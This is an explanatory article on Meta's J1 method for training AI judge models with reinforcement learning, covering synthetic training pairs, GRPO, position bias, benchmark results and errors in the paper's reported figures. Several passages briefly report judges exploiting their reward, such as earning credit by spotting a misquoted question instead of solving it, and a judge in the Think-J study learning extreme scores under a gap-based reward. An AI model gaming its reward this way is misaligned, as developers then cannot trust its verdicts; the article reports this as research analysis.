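# J1: Training AI Judges to Reason with Reinforcement Learning

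## What an AI judge does and why Meta trained one to reason

J1 is a method for training a large language model to judge answers written by other language models. Chenxi Whitehouse, Tianlu Wang and five colleagues at Meta published it in May 2025. A model trained this way reads a user's request and one or two answers to it, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict or a score. The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model earns a reward when its verdict matches a label the researchers fixed in advance.

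Researchers call a model in this role an LLM (large language model) judge. The reasoning it writes before its verdict is called its thinking trace.

### Where developers use judgments

After its initial training on raw text, a language model usually goes through a second stage in which it generates answers and receives a score for each. People are far too slow to score millions of answers, so AI judges can do it instead. After training, a developer can have the model write sixteen answers to one question and let a judge choose which one the user sees, which is called best-of-N. Judges also grade benchmarks whose questions have no answer key. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the same uses.

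One project can rely on judges at several of these points. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens to a model's character when training rewards misbehavior, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to assign the training reward for helpfulness and to grade how harmful the answers were. A second Claude model filtered the training examples. As a check, the researchers re-graded 300 requests for harmfulness with a DeepSeek model and got a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high, but two language models can agree because they make the same mistake.

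Judges are better at some of these tasks than others. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou et al., 2025) tested ten judge models on the output of eight other models. The judges did about as well as specialized reward models at picking the best of several finished answers, but consistently worse at choosing between partial solutions step by step. Their written criticism did not help the other models improve their answers.

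### A score without reasons

The older tool for this work is the scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers typically build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number, then training the model on preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one worse (the rejected answer).

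The labels only say which answer won, so the developer needs a way to get from wins to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers. Suppose r_a is 2.0 and r_b is 0.5. Then sigmoid(2.0 − 0.5) is about 0.82, so the model gives answer a an 82% chance of being preferred. If the label agrees, the training penalty is −ln(0.82), or about 0.2, and training barely changes the scores. If the label favors b, the penalty is −ln(0.18), or about 1.7, and training lowers r_a and raises r_b by much more.

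The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 does not mean "good" or "bad" on its own.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scalar reward models have two weaknesses. Their scores are often poorly calibrated and generalize poorly to new kinds of prompts. They also produce each score in one step, so a developer cannot improve a judgment by giving the model more time to think.

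An LLM judge can work through a problem itself before evaluating the answers. One of J1's published thinking traces covers a school-competition-style math problem: add up each two-element subset of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, then add up all the sums. The judge first works out that each number appears in five of the 15 subsets and that the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. It then notes that the first answer reached 105 and finds the addition error that made the second answer wrong.

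A scalar reward model might well have ranked that pair correctly too, but nobody could have told why from its score. The judge's reasoning also varies from one run to the next, so a developer can run the judge many times and take the majority verdict, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with 32 reasoning traces per pair. Each trace takes a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). A readable trace doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it.

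### One answer or two

A pairwise judge takes a prompt x and two answers, a and b, writes a thinking trace t, and outputs a verdict y on which answer is better, or a score for each. A pointwise judge evaluates a single answer and outputs t and a score s. In J1, the score ranges from 0 to 10 and can have one decimal place.

Comparing two answers helps a pairwise judge because the flaws of one are often easiest to see beside the other. But it can also lead to position bias, which is a judge's tendency to let the order of the answers affect its verdict. For example, a judge might pick whichever answer it read first whenever a pair is hard to call. Its verdict would then flip if the answers were swapped, even though their quality hadn't changed. J1's prompt includes an explicit instruction to ignore the order. Whitehouse and colleagues apparently didn't think this was enough, because they also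 trained the judge on every pair in both orders.

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, so the order of the answers cannot bias it. But it has nothing to compare the answer with, and it often gives two answers the same score, which doesn't help someone choose between them. It does need far fewer judgments when there are many answers. Scoring sixteen answers takes sixteen judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge compares each pair in both orders. The J1 team eventually trained one model to do both kinds of judging, which they call a multitask judge.

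### Rewards that a rule can check

By early 2025, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was a well-known way to teach models to reason without anyone writing out good reasoning for them to copy. The model attempts a problem several times, a fixed rule checks the result of each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts, including their reasoning, more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, which Whitehouse and colleagues name as their example.

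Mathematics suits this recipe very well. For example, an isosceles right triangle whose hypotenuse runs from (5, −5) to (−1, −1) has an area of 13, and a short program can check whether the last line of a model's solution gives 13. The check takes almost no compute, and confident writing can't make a wrong answer pass.

When a model writes a wedding toast, there is no correct toast to compare it with. A program can check parts of some open-ended requests, such as a 15-word limit or a required word, but a summary can meet both conditions and still be bad. A verifiable reward therefore seemed impossible for most of what people ask chatbots to do. Developers instead used scalar reward models, whose scores are learned estimates of what people like.

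J1's central idea is to build pairs of answers so that one is better than the other, for both open-ended requests and mathematics. The judge reasons about each pair and earns a reward for picking the better answer.

There is no single right wedding toast, but researchers can know which of two toasts is worse if they had a model write it for a slightly different request. The judge's task then has a right answer, as a math problem does, so the training method that worked for mathematics applies.

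The labels are only as reliable as the method used to construct the pairs. In real use, a judge will mostly compare answers that both address the right question and differ in subtler ways, and only tests can show whether skill on the constructed pairs carries over to those comparisons.

### From prompted judges to trained ones

The first LLM judges had no special training. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues prompted existing chat models to compare answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Such models could also be prompted to reason before giving a verdict, but how well they reasoned depended on what they had already learned from other training.

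Data for training a judge to reason better was scarce. Human preferences are expensive to collect, and few written examples existed of how to reason through an evaluation. In August 2024, Tianlu Wang, Ilia Kulikov and colleagues addressed both problems in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They prompted a model to produce pairs of answers in which one was worse by design, then had the same model judge the pairs and write out its reasoning. Because the researchers knew which answer should win, they could separate the correct judgments from the wrong ones, train the model on that labelled data, and repeat the process with the improved judge. Without any human preference labels, the resulting judge matched or beat reward models that started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and used human labels.

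So the trick of building the pairs predates J1 by most of a year.

In January 2025, Swarnadeep Saha and colleagues introduced EvalPlanner in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. Earlier judges often had to follow a hand-designed format, such as a list of criteria or a set of verification questions. With EvalPlanner, the model instead writes its own plan for evaluating the answers, carries it out, and then gives its verdict.

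Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, researchers collect outputs from the model, sort them into better and worse ones, here by whether the reasoning led to the right verdict, and adjust the model to make the better outputs more likely relative to the worse ones. The method is offline, meaning the model learns from a batch collected beforehand. EvalPlanner went through two such rounds. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new attempts as it changes, so the rewards always apply to its current reasoning. Saha and colleagues also suggested that judges like EvalPlanner might serve as reward models for training other models, but left that for later.

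J1 reused EvalPlanner's training pairs but replaced DPO with online reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues kept the data the same so that a difference in results would be evidence about the training method. Four of EvalPlanner's five authors are among J1's seven, as are five of the ten who wrote *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

Other groups were also using reinforcement learning to train judges that reason at about the same time. DeepSeek-GRM and JudgeLRM appeared around April 2025, and RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model followed in May. This makes J1's contribution narrower than its abstract might suggest. Whitehouse and colleagues claim as new that they trained only on synthetic pairs, addressed position bias directly, and trained a pointwise judge from labels that only indicate which of two answers is better. They also used far less data than DeepSeek-GRM, whose reinforcement learning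 stage alone used 237,000 samples, compared with J1's 22,000 pairs.

The approach has since spread. In October 2025 Xu and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained judges that can also write and run code while they reason, which helps when a verdict depends on an exact calculation. The developers of a language model for India then trained their own judge, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). They started from Gemma 4, an open model, and used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the same reinforcement learning method as J1. Their judge scores each of two answers for helpfulness and ranks them. It earns 4 points for the correct ranking, loses half a point if its scores contradict its ranking, and receives −8 if a program cannot read its verdict.

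### The paper's versions, and another J1

The May 2025 version of the J1 paper covers two judges, which Meta built on its own Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An October 2025 revision added the multitask judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) then presented *J1* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Because the versions cover different judges, a claim about J1 may not apply to all of them. The claim that J1 beats OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on some benchmarks, for instance, is about the Qwen judge, not the Llama ones.

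Meta does not seem to have released the trained weights, which others would need to run these judges. In their reproducibility statement, Whitehouse and colleagues point to their prompts, training settings and the open-source software they built on, but they don't mention weights, and their ICLR poster doesn't link to any. The downloadable judge called J1-7B-RL is from a different project by Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025), who in *J1* gave the same name to their 7-billion-parameter judge in the same month.

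## How a J1 judge is trained

Each J1 judge starts as an ordinary chat model. The 8-billion-parameter (8B) judge starts from Llama 3.1, the 70B judge from Llama 3.3 and the 32B judge from Qwen3. The model learned which ways of reasoning worked from the rewards its own attempts earned, without any examples of good judging from Meta's team.

### Building pairs with a known winner

The training set has about 22,000 pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues took about 17,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and 5,000 from MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. Saha and colleagues counted 17,588 WildChat pairs and 4,141 MATH pairs in the same data, so the number of MATH pairs is probably closer to 4,000.

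To make the MATH pairs, Saha and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, write several solutions to each problem. They labeled solutions with the right final answer as chosen and those with a wrong one as rejected. A problem yielded a pair only if Mixtral got at least one solution right and at least one wrong, so the easiest and hardest problems were excluded.

WildChat requests have no answer key, so their pairs come from the method in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Mixtral answers the user's request, and that becomes the chosen answer. It then writes a closely related request with a different meaning and answers it as well as it can. This second answer becomes the rejected one for the original request.

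One of the published pairs starts from a puzzle about whether three objects can be placed in a line so that the table is right of the bag, the table is left of the box, and the bag is right of the box. The first two conditions give the order bag, table, box. That puts the bag to the left of the box, which contradicts the third condition, and the chosen answer correctly concludes that the arrangement is impossible.

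Mixtral's altered version keeps the first statement but places the box left of the table and the bag left of the box. The order bag, box, table satisfies all three statements, so the rejected answer, that this arrangement is possible, is correct for the altered puzzle but wrong for the original.

A judge can get this pair right by solving the puzzle or by noticing that the rejected answer misquotes the question, putting the box to the left of the table when the user put the table to the left of the box. Both methods earn the same reward, though the second takes much less skill.

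So "verifiable" has a weaker meaning here than in mathematics. The training program can verify that the judge's verdict matches the label, but nobody checked the WildChat labels themselves. Suppose Mixtral had wrongly answered "possible" to the original puzzle, and its altered version had kept the contradiction. The rejected answer would then have been correct, and training would have rewarded the judge for picking the wrong one. The MATH labels are more reliable because they rest on known final answers, although a chosen solution could still reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

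The WildChat requests are also less varied than the name suggests. *Self-Taught Evaluators* used Mixtral to sort them by category and kept 20,582 from the "reasoning" category, expecting these to be challenging. That choice seems to have worked well. Training Llama 3 70B on pairs from the reasoning requests raised its score on RewardBench, a test for judges and reward models, from 75.4 to 83.5, while pairs from coding requests raised it to only 79.4. But as a result, J1's "non-verifiable" training data contains many puzzles like this one, which do have right answers, and probably few open-ended writing requests, such as for a wedding toast.

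### The reward for a verdict

A pairwise judge's basic reward is 1 for picking the answer labeled as better and 0 for picking the other. Whitehouse and colleagues kept both orderings of each answer pair in the same training batch.

They also tried a stricter rule, the consistency reward, under which the judge earns 1 only if it picks the chosen answer in both orders. The table shows the average reward per verdict under each rule, assuming the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent.

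| Judge's behavior | Basic rule | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the chosen answer | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "A" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answers "A" 80% of the time, whatever the answers contain | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A judge that always answers "A" is right when the chosen answer comes first and wrong when it comes second, so it earns half the available reward under the basic rule. A judge that ignores the content and answers "A" with any probability p also averages 0.5. Training in both orders therefore removes any gain from position bias but doesn't penalize it. Under the consistency reward, the same judge averages p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5, so leaning toward either position lowers its reward.

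The main 8B judge apparently used the basic rule, since its published scores match those of the run without the consistency reward.

### Learning to score from pairs alone

A pointwise judge is harder to train this way because nobody has labelled the answers with correct scores, such as 7.5 out of 10. Whitehouse and colleagues worked around this by splitting each pair into two tasks, so that the judge reads the request with one answer at a time and scores it without seeing the other. The training program then compares the two scores. The judge receives a reward of 1 if the chosen answer scored higher, for example 7.5 against 6.0, and 0 if it scored lower.

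Scores of 2.0 and 1.9 would also earn a reward of 1, as would 10 and 0. The reward depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine what a 7.5 means or how far apart two scores should be. It also applies to both scores together. If the judge gives a good answer a sensible 7.5 but gives the bad one 8.0, it earns no reward, and training discourages both scores.

The pairwise judge has three versions, which give only a verdict, only a score for each answer, or both. When it gives only scores, it receives a reward of 1 if the chosen answer scores higher. When it gives both, the reward depends only on the verdict, and the scores are an intermediate step toward it.

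The multitask judge combines pointwise training with the scores-only form of pairwise training, using the same pairs for both.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Both methods compare an output's reward with the expected reward. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead has the model write several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

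J1 writes five outputs for each prompt. Suppose three of them reach the right verdict and two don't, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each output then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct output gets (1 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about −1.22. Training then makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

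Every token in an output, including its thinking trace, gets the same advantage, so a reward for the verdict also trains the reasoning. This makes sound steps less likely when they lead to a wrong verdict, and poor ones more likely when the verdict is right. These errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs.

For each token, training tries to increase the following quantity:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

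Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote the output. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range. With ε at 0.2, a common value, the clipped term stops increasing once a token in a successful output is 20% more likely than it was. KL measures how far the judge has drifted from its starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

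If all five outputs earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing about judging from that group. If the judge is right 90% of the time on a pair, all five outputs agree about 59% of the time, compared with about 9% if it is right only 60% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs the judge is unsure about.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training models for mathematics, deals with this waste by discarding groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score on a competition exam from 42 to 50.

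Zero advantages help J1 when a WildChat label is wrong and all five outputs disagree with it. The outputs all earn 0, so the bad label has no effect. If the outputs are split, the judge can still learn the wrong verdict from the mislabelled pair. Zero advantages also limit how much either reward rule can reduce position bias, because a judge that always answered "A" would get equal rewards within each group and never change.

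### Settings, and what happened when the team varied them

Whitehouse and colleagues used a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of one millionth, and limited inputs and outputs to 4,096 tokens each. They sampled outputs at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Training ran on 8 Nvidia A100 chips for the 8B judge, 32 for the 32B judge and 64 for the 70B judge. They set β to 0.01 for the 8B judge after trying several values, and to 0 for the 70B judge to encourage more exploration.

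They also trained versions of the 8B pairwise judge, each with one change, and tested them on five benchmarks of answer pairs with known winners. The averages below are recomputed from the five individual scores.

| Version of the 8B judge | PPE | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59.8 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 | 61.8 |
| Negative reward for a wrong verdict | 59.6 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 | 60.5 |
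| Extra reward for correct format | 59.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 61.3 |
| Prompt to plan first, then evaluate | 59.0 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 62.2 |
| No KL penalty | 59.6 | 84.9 | 42.9 | 69.8 | 48.3 | 61.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 59.1 | 84.1 | 39.4 | 71.7 | 42.4 | 59.3 |

Two of the paper's tables give the default judge an average of 63.9, but its five scores average 61.8. The KL penalty appears to improve the judge by 2.8 points when calculated from the printed averages, but the improvement is about 0.7 points when calculated from the correct one.

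Even the 0.7-point difference may be due to chance. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs and JudgeBench only 350, but each counts for a fifth of the average, so random variation alone could move the average by nearly a point.

The negative-reward run replaced rewards of 0 with −1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. If the team used the standard formula, this run nearly repeated the default one, unless they treated outputs without a readable verdict differently. Its average was 1.3 points lower. That gap looks more like normal variation between two runs of the same setup than support for Whitehouse and colleagues' conclusion that negative rewards slightly hurt performance. The effects of the format reward, the prompt and the KL penalty are all smaller than this gap.

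The entropy bonus is the most likely to have had a real effect. It encourages variety by adding a reward for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. With the bonus, the average fell by 2.5 points, and the team noticed that the judge's output became longer and more repetitive.

### What the judge writes

As training goes on, the thinking traces of most pairwise judges settle at around 500 tokens. Pointwise judges score one answer at a time, so their traces are shorter, usually 300 to 400 tokens. Scoring both answers in a pair separately therefore takes 600 to 800 tokens, more than comparing them once.

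The traces typically contain criteria for a good answer, the judge's own reference answer, a check of whether each answer is correct, and a comparison. In one trace, the judge compares two answers to the problem about the isosceles right triangle with an area of 13. The wrong answer used the hypotenuse as the base and one of the shorter sides as the height, and got 26. The judge notes that these two sides don't meet at a right angle, then redoes the multiplication and finds that even the flawed method gives about 18.4.

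On open-ended requests, the judge has less to check. One user asked about the rules for protective equipment against arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge, and wanted the answer to cover only qualified workers. The judge preferred the answer that began with who may do the work and marked the other down for adding a point about training colleagues. That reading is reasonable, but another careful reader might have welcomed the extra point.

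Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as learning to outline criteria, write reference answers and recheck its work. Only the rechecking goes beyond their default prompt, which asks the judge for criteria, a detailed comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer. Training may well have made the judge better at all of these, but their presence in the traces is weak evidence that it discovered them on its own.

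### Two recipes that made different choices

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, trained their judges on human preference data. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate examples of good reasoning, which were judgments DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 707 difficult and varied pairs. They cut R1's long deliberation and kept only the short explanation at the end.

With Llama 3 8B, online reinforcement learning alone scored 80.8 on RewardBench. Training first on the shortened examples raised the score to 84.1, but training first on the full-length examples lowered it to 78.7. J1 skips this stage, so its judges might also have gained from a few hundred short examples, although nobody has tested that on J1's data.

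*Think-J* also compares online GRPO with an offline method based on DPO, which is relevant to the change J1 made to EvalPlanner's method. GRPO scored 0.9 points higher with Llama 3 8B and 2.0 points higher with Qwen2.5 7B, which slightly favors J1's choice.

Format rewards made a much bigger difference in Huang and colleagues' experiments than in J1's. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for badly formatted output, their 32B judge's performance fell from 90.5 to 79.4. They also tried a reward based on the gap between the two answers' scores, and the judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100. J1's reward doesn't encourage this in its pointwise judge, because a gap of 0.1 gets the same reward as a gap of 10.

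In the Salesforce paper *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) focused on position bias. They started from a 7B model already trained as a judge and used about 10,000 pairs, all built from math and reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Their main change was to GRPO. J1 treats the two orders of a pair as separate prompts with separate groups, whereas J4R samples 16 outputs for each order and sums two advantages for each output, one relative to the outputs for the same order and one relative to all 32.

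On JudgeBench, the starting model judged 49.1% of pairs correctly in both orders. Ordinary GRPO with every pair included in both orders, which is close to J1's approach, raised this to 51.7%. J4R's method raised it to 56.9% in half the training time. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues kept only the advantage relative to all 32 outputs, the judge didn't improve on the starting model.

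## How well J1 judges, and how that is measured

Researchers test a judge by giving it pairs of answers in which the better one is already known and counting how often it picks correctly. Whitehouse and colleagues used five such benchmarks. The largest, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two halves that test different things.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Which answer counts as better | Orders the judge must get right |
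|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 10,200 | The one a human voter preferred | One |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 | The correct one, on exam, math, coding and instruction-following questions | One |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | The better one, on chat, safety and reasoning prompts | One |
| RM-Bench | 4,000 | The correct one, when the error is subtle or the style misleading | One |
| JudgeBench | 350 | The correct one of two GPT-4o answers to a hard question | Both |
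| FollowBenchEval | 205 | The one that meets every constraint in the request | Both |

The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. A judge's PPE score is the average of its scores on the two halves.

The benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that scores on RewardBench are close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes well between good judges. JudgeBench was much harder when it came out, and GPT-4o did only slightly better on it than random guessing (*JudgeBench*, 2024). Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval by sampling both answers in a pair from the same small model, so a judge can't rely on differences in writing style.

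All five measure agreement with labels, which is not the same as being useful for training another model.

### Why the order matters

Whitehouse and colleagues measured position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time, and gave credit only if it picked the better answer both times. On the other benchmarks, they showed the judge each pair once, in a random order.

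A judge that always picks the first answer earns no consistency reward, and it also gets 0% under this strict measure, compared with 50% under ordinary accuracy. Random guessing gets 25%, so the 8B J1 judge's 42.0 on JudgeBench is well above chance. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) lists that 42.0 in a table of many models' scores, where a reader could easily mistake it for ordinary accuracy and conclude that the judge does worse than chance.

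Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for that judge, judged 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs correctly with the responses in one order, 42.3% in the other order and only 32.3% in both. Testing only the first order would have given more than double the score for both orders.

A verdict flip occurs when swapping the order of two answers changes which one the judge prefers. The judge is then right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy on flipped pairs averages 50%. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench and found that they were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip, so their stable verdicts were more reliable than their flipped ones but still often wrong.

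### The main results

The rival models here date from 2024 and 2025.

| Judge | Year | Average of five benchmarks | PPE | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 2024 | 48.3 | 55.5 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 2025 | 56.1 | 54.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 2025 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 2024 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 2025 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 56.6 |
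| J1 70B | 2025 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, before training | 2025 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| J1 32B (multitask) | 2025 | 80.8 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 68.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 77.4 | 72.1 | 75.7 |

J1 training raised the average score by 13.5 points for the 8B Llama model and 10.7 for the 70B Llama model, but by only 3.5 for the 32B Qwen3 model. Qwen3 probably had less to gain because it had already learned to reason at length before answering, whereas the Llama models were ordinary chat models. On JudgeBench, Qwen3 judged only two more of the 350 pairs correctly after training.

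General training in reasoning doesn't explain all of J1's gains, though, and some seem to come from practice at judging. DeepSeek had trained the same 70B Llama model to imitate 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning. The resulting model averaged 67.4 as a judge, well below J1's 75.0, and on JudgeBench it scored 46.0, slightly worse than the original Llama.

The 32B judge beats o3 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval, and loses to it on PPE and JudgeBench. It beats R1 on everything except PPE. J1 was a strong judge for its size in 2025, though neither o3 nor R1 was specially trained as a judge. Newer systems have since passed it. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores of 82.1 and 85.2 for judges built on two Qwen3.5 models.

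### How far to trust the comparisons

EvalPlanner was trained on the same pairs with DPO, so it is the closest comparison for J1's reinforcement learning. J1 leads it by 5.7 points at 8B and 1.8 at 70B. The 70B lead is less certain because of a discrepancy on RM-Bench. Saha and colleagues describe EvalPlanner's score of 82.1 there as position-consistent accuracy, but Whitehouse and colleagues reprint it as single-order accuracy, next to 82.7 for J1. If the original description is right, J1 leads by 0.6 points on an easier measure and would probably trail if both models were scored the same way. The 70B Llama model's RM-Bench score has the same problem, so J1's 13.2-point gain over it there may also be overstated.

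Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each judge to report. When several versions are about equally good, one often scores highest by chance, so J1's RewardBench scores are probably a little too high. The effect should be small compared with the 70B judge's gain from 85.4 to 93.3. But EvalPlanner's 70B judge scored slightly higher, at 93.8, even though its team chose versions using separate data.

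J1's weakest results are on human preferences. In the 2025 version of the paper, training raised the 70B judge's score on PPE Correctness from 65.7 to 72.9, but raised its agreement with human voters only from 65.9 to 66.3. The gain in agreement is about 40 more pairs out of 10,200, which could easily be chance. For the 32B judge, the published PPE scores imply that agreement rose from about 66.5 to 66.8. Only the 8B judge's agreement clearly improved, from 56.4 to 60.3.

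People disagree about which answer they like, and even R1 reached only 68.0, so there may not have been much room to improve. But a scalar reward model from DeepSeek, trained on 237,000 preference pairs, scored 68.3. J1's training pairs contain constructed mistakes and no human votes, so it makes sense that the larger judges learned more from them about correctness than about taste.

### Reducing position bias

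Whitehouse and colleagues compared three ways of training the 8B pairwise judge. The scores below are percentages of PPE Correctness pairs, and the "wrong in both" column is derived from the published accuracies.

| Training | Right in the first order | Right in both | Wrong in both | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 44.1 |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
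| Each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

Showing each pair in both orders made almost no difference here compared with using one random order, which is consistent with the basic reward not penalizing position bias. But on JudgeBench, using both orders raised position-consistent accuracy from 36.6 to 42.0.

With the consistency reward, the judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped about eight points less often. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, rose by nearly five points, but the share it judged wrongly in both orders rose by nearly six. Its accuracy in a single order fell slightly. So on this benchmark, the reward made the judge more consistent but no better at telling which answer was correct. That could still help, for example, a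 developer who wants rankings that don't depend on the order of the answers.

On JudgeBench, the judge trained in both orders was right on 63.1% of pairs in one order and 51.4% in the other. With the consistency reward, the figures were 52.3% and 64.6%. The gap stayed about the same size but reversed, which suggests that the judge now tended to pick the response in the other position.

A bigger model helped more than either change to the training. The 70B judge, trained with both response orders and no consistency reward, changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs when the responses were swapped, and was right in both orders on 61.2%. Most of the specialized judges in *JudgePanel* (2026) still had position bias.

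### Comparing one answer at a time

A pointwise judge's verdict can't change with the order of the responses, but the judge can score them as a tie, which Whitehouse and colleagues count as a failure. Their ICLR poster compares the formats at 32B on PPE Correctness. The last column is calculated from the published figures, with half credit for each tie and the pairwise judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders.

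| 32B judge | Right in the first order | Position-consistent accuracy | Flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 74.6 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 74.4 |
| Pointwise | – | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| Multitask, used pairwise | 76.8 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Multitask, used pointwise | – | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

Under the strict measure, the pointwise judge beats the pairwise one by 4.1 points. With half credit, the lead shrinks to 1.4 points, and for the multitask judge the pairwise format is slightly ahead. The same calculation gives 58.5 for pointwise and 58.8 for pairwise at 8B, and 71.9 and 72.6 at 70B. The two formats are about equally good at recognizing the better answer. The pointwise judge leads under the strict measure mostly because a tie counts as one failure, while a pairwise judge has to be right twice.

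Learning both tasks from the same pairs improved accuracy in both formats, but the pairwise verdicts became less stable, with flips rising from 14.5% to 17.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues report only one judge of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

Pointwise scores also sit closer together than the scores a pairwise judge gives, which makes ties more likely.

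### Judging the same pair 32 times

Repeating a judgment helps the pointwise judge far more than the pairwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues had the 70B judges produce 32 judgments for each PPE Correctness pair, then averaged the pointwise scores and took the majority pairwise verdict.

| 70B judge | One judgment | 32 judgments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average score | 65.0 | 74.8 | 9.8 |
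| Pairwise, majority verdict | 72.9 | 73.7 | 0.8 |

Most of the difference comes from ties. The pointwise judge tied on 13.7% of pairs when it scored each answer once. Two answers that both get a 7.5 the first time might average 7.53 and 7.41 over 32 scores, which breaks the tie. Breaking the ties at random would get half of them right and add about 6.9 points. The other 2.9 points or so come from choosing better than chance on the tied pairs and from averaging out random errors in the scores.

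A pairwise judge that outputs a verdict has no ties to break, so voting helps only when the judge usually picks the better answer but happened to pick the other one the first time. If it prefers the wrong answer in 70% of its attempts, a vote among 32 attempts is more likely to be wrong than a single attempt. The small gain from voting suggests that when the 70B judge makes a mistake, it would usually make the same mistake in most of its attempts.

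Random sampling alone does not improve the judges' results. The pointwise judge got 64.9 with one randomly sampled score per answer, about the same as with its default setting, which always takes the most likely next token. The pairwise judge averaged 72.8 across eight runs with random sampling.

Ties seem to be even more common on open-ended chat. On PPE Preference, the 70B pointwise judge scored 50.6 with one judgment per answer and 65.1 with 32. The 50.6 probably reflects a large share of ties rather than guessing. When using a pointwise judge to choose between two chat answers, it therefore helps to score each answer several times. At 300 to 400 tokens per score, scoring both answers 32 times takes roughly 19,000 to 26,000 tokens.

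One number in the pointwise results looks like a misprint. With 32 judgments, the 70B judge's five category scores average 77.8, but the published average is 74.8. The two would match if the coding score were about 67 instead of the printed 81.9.

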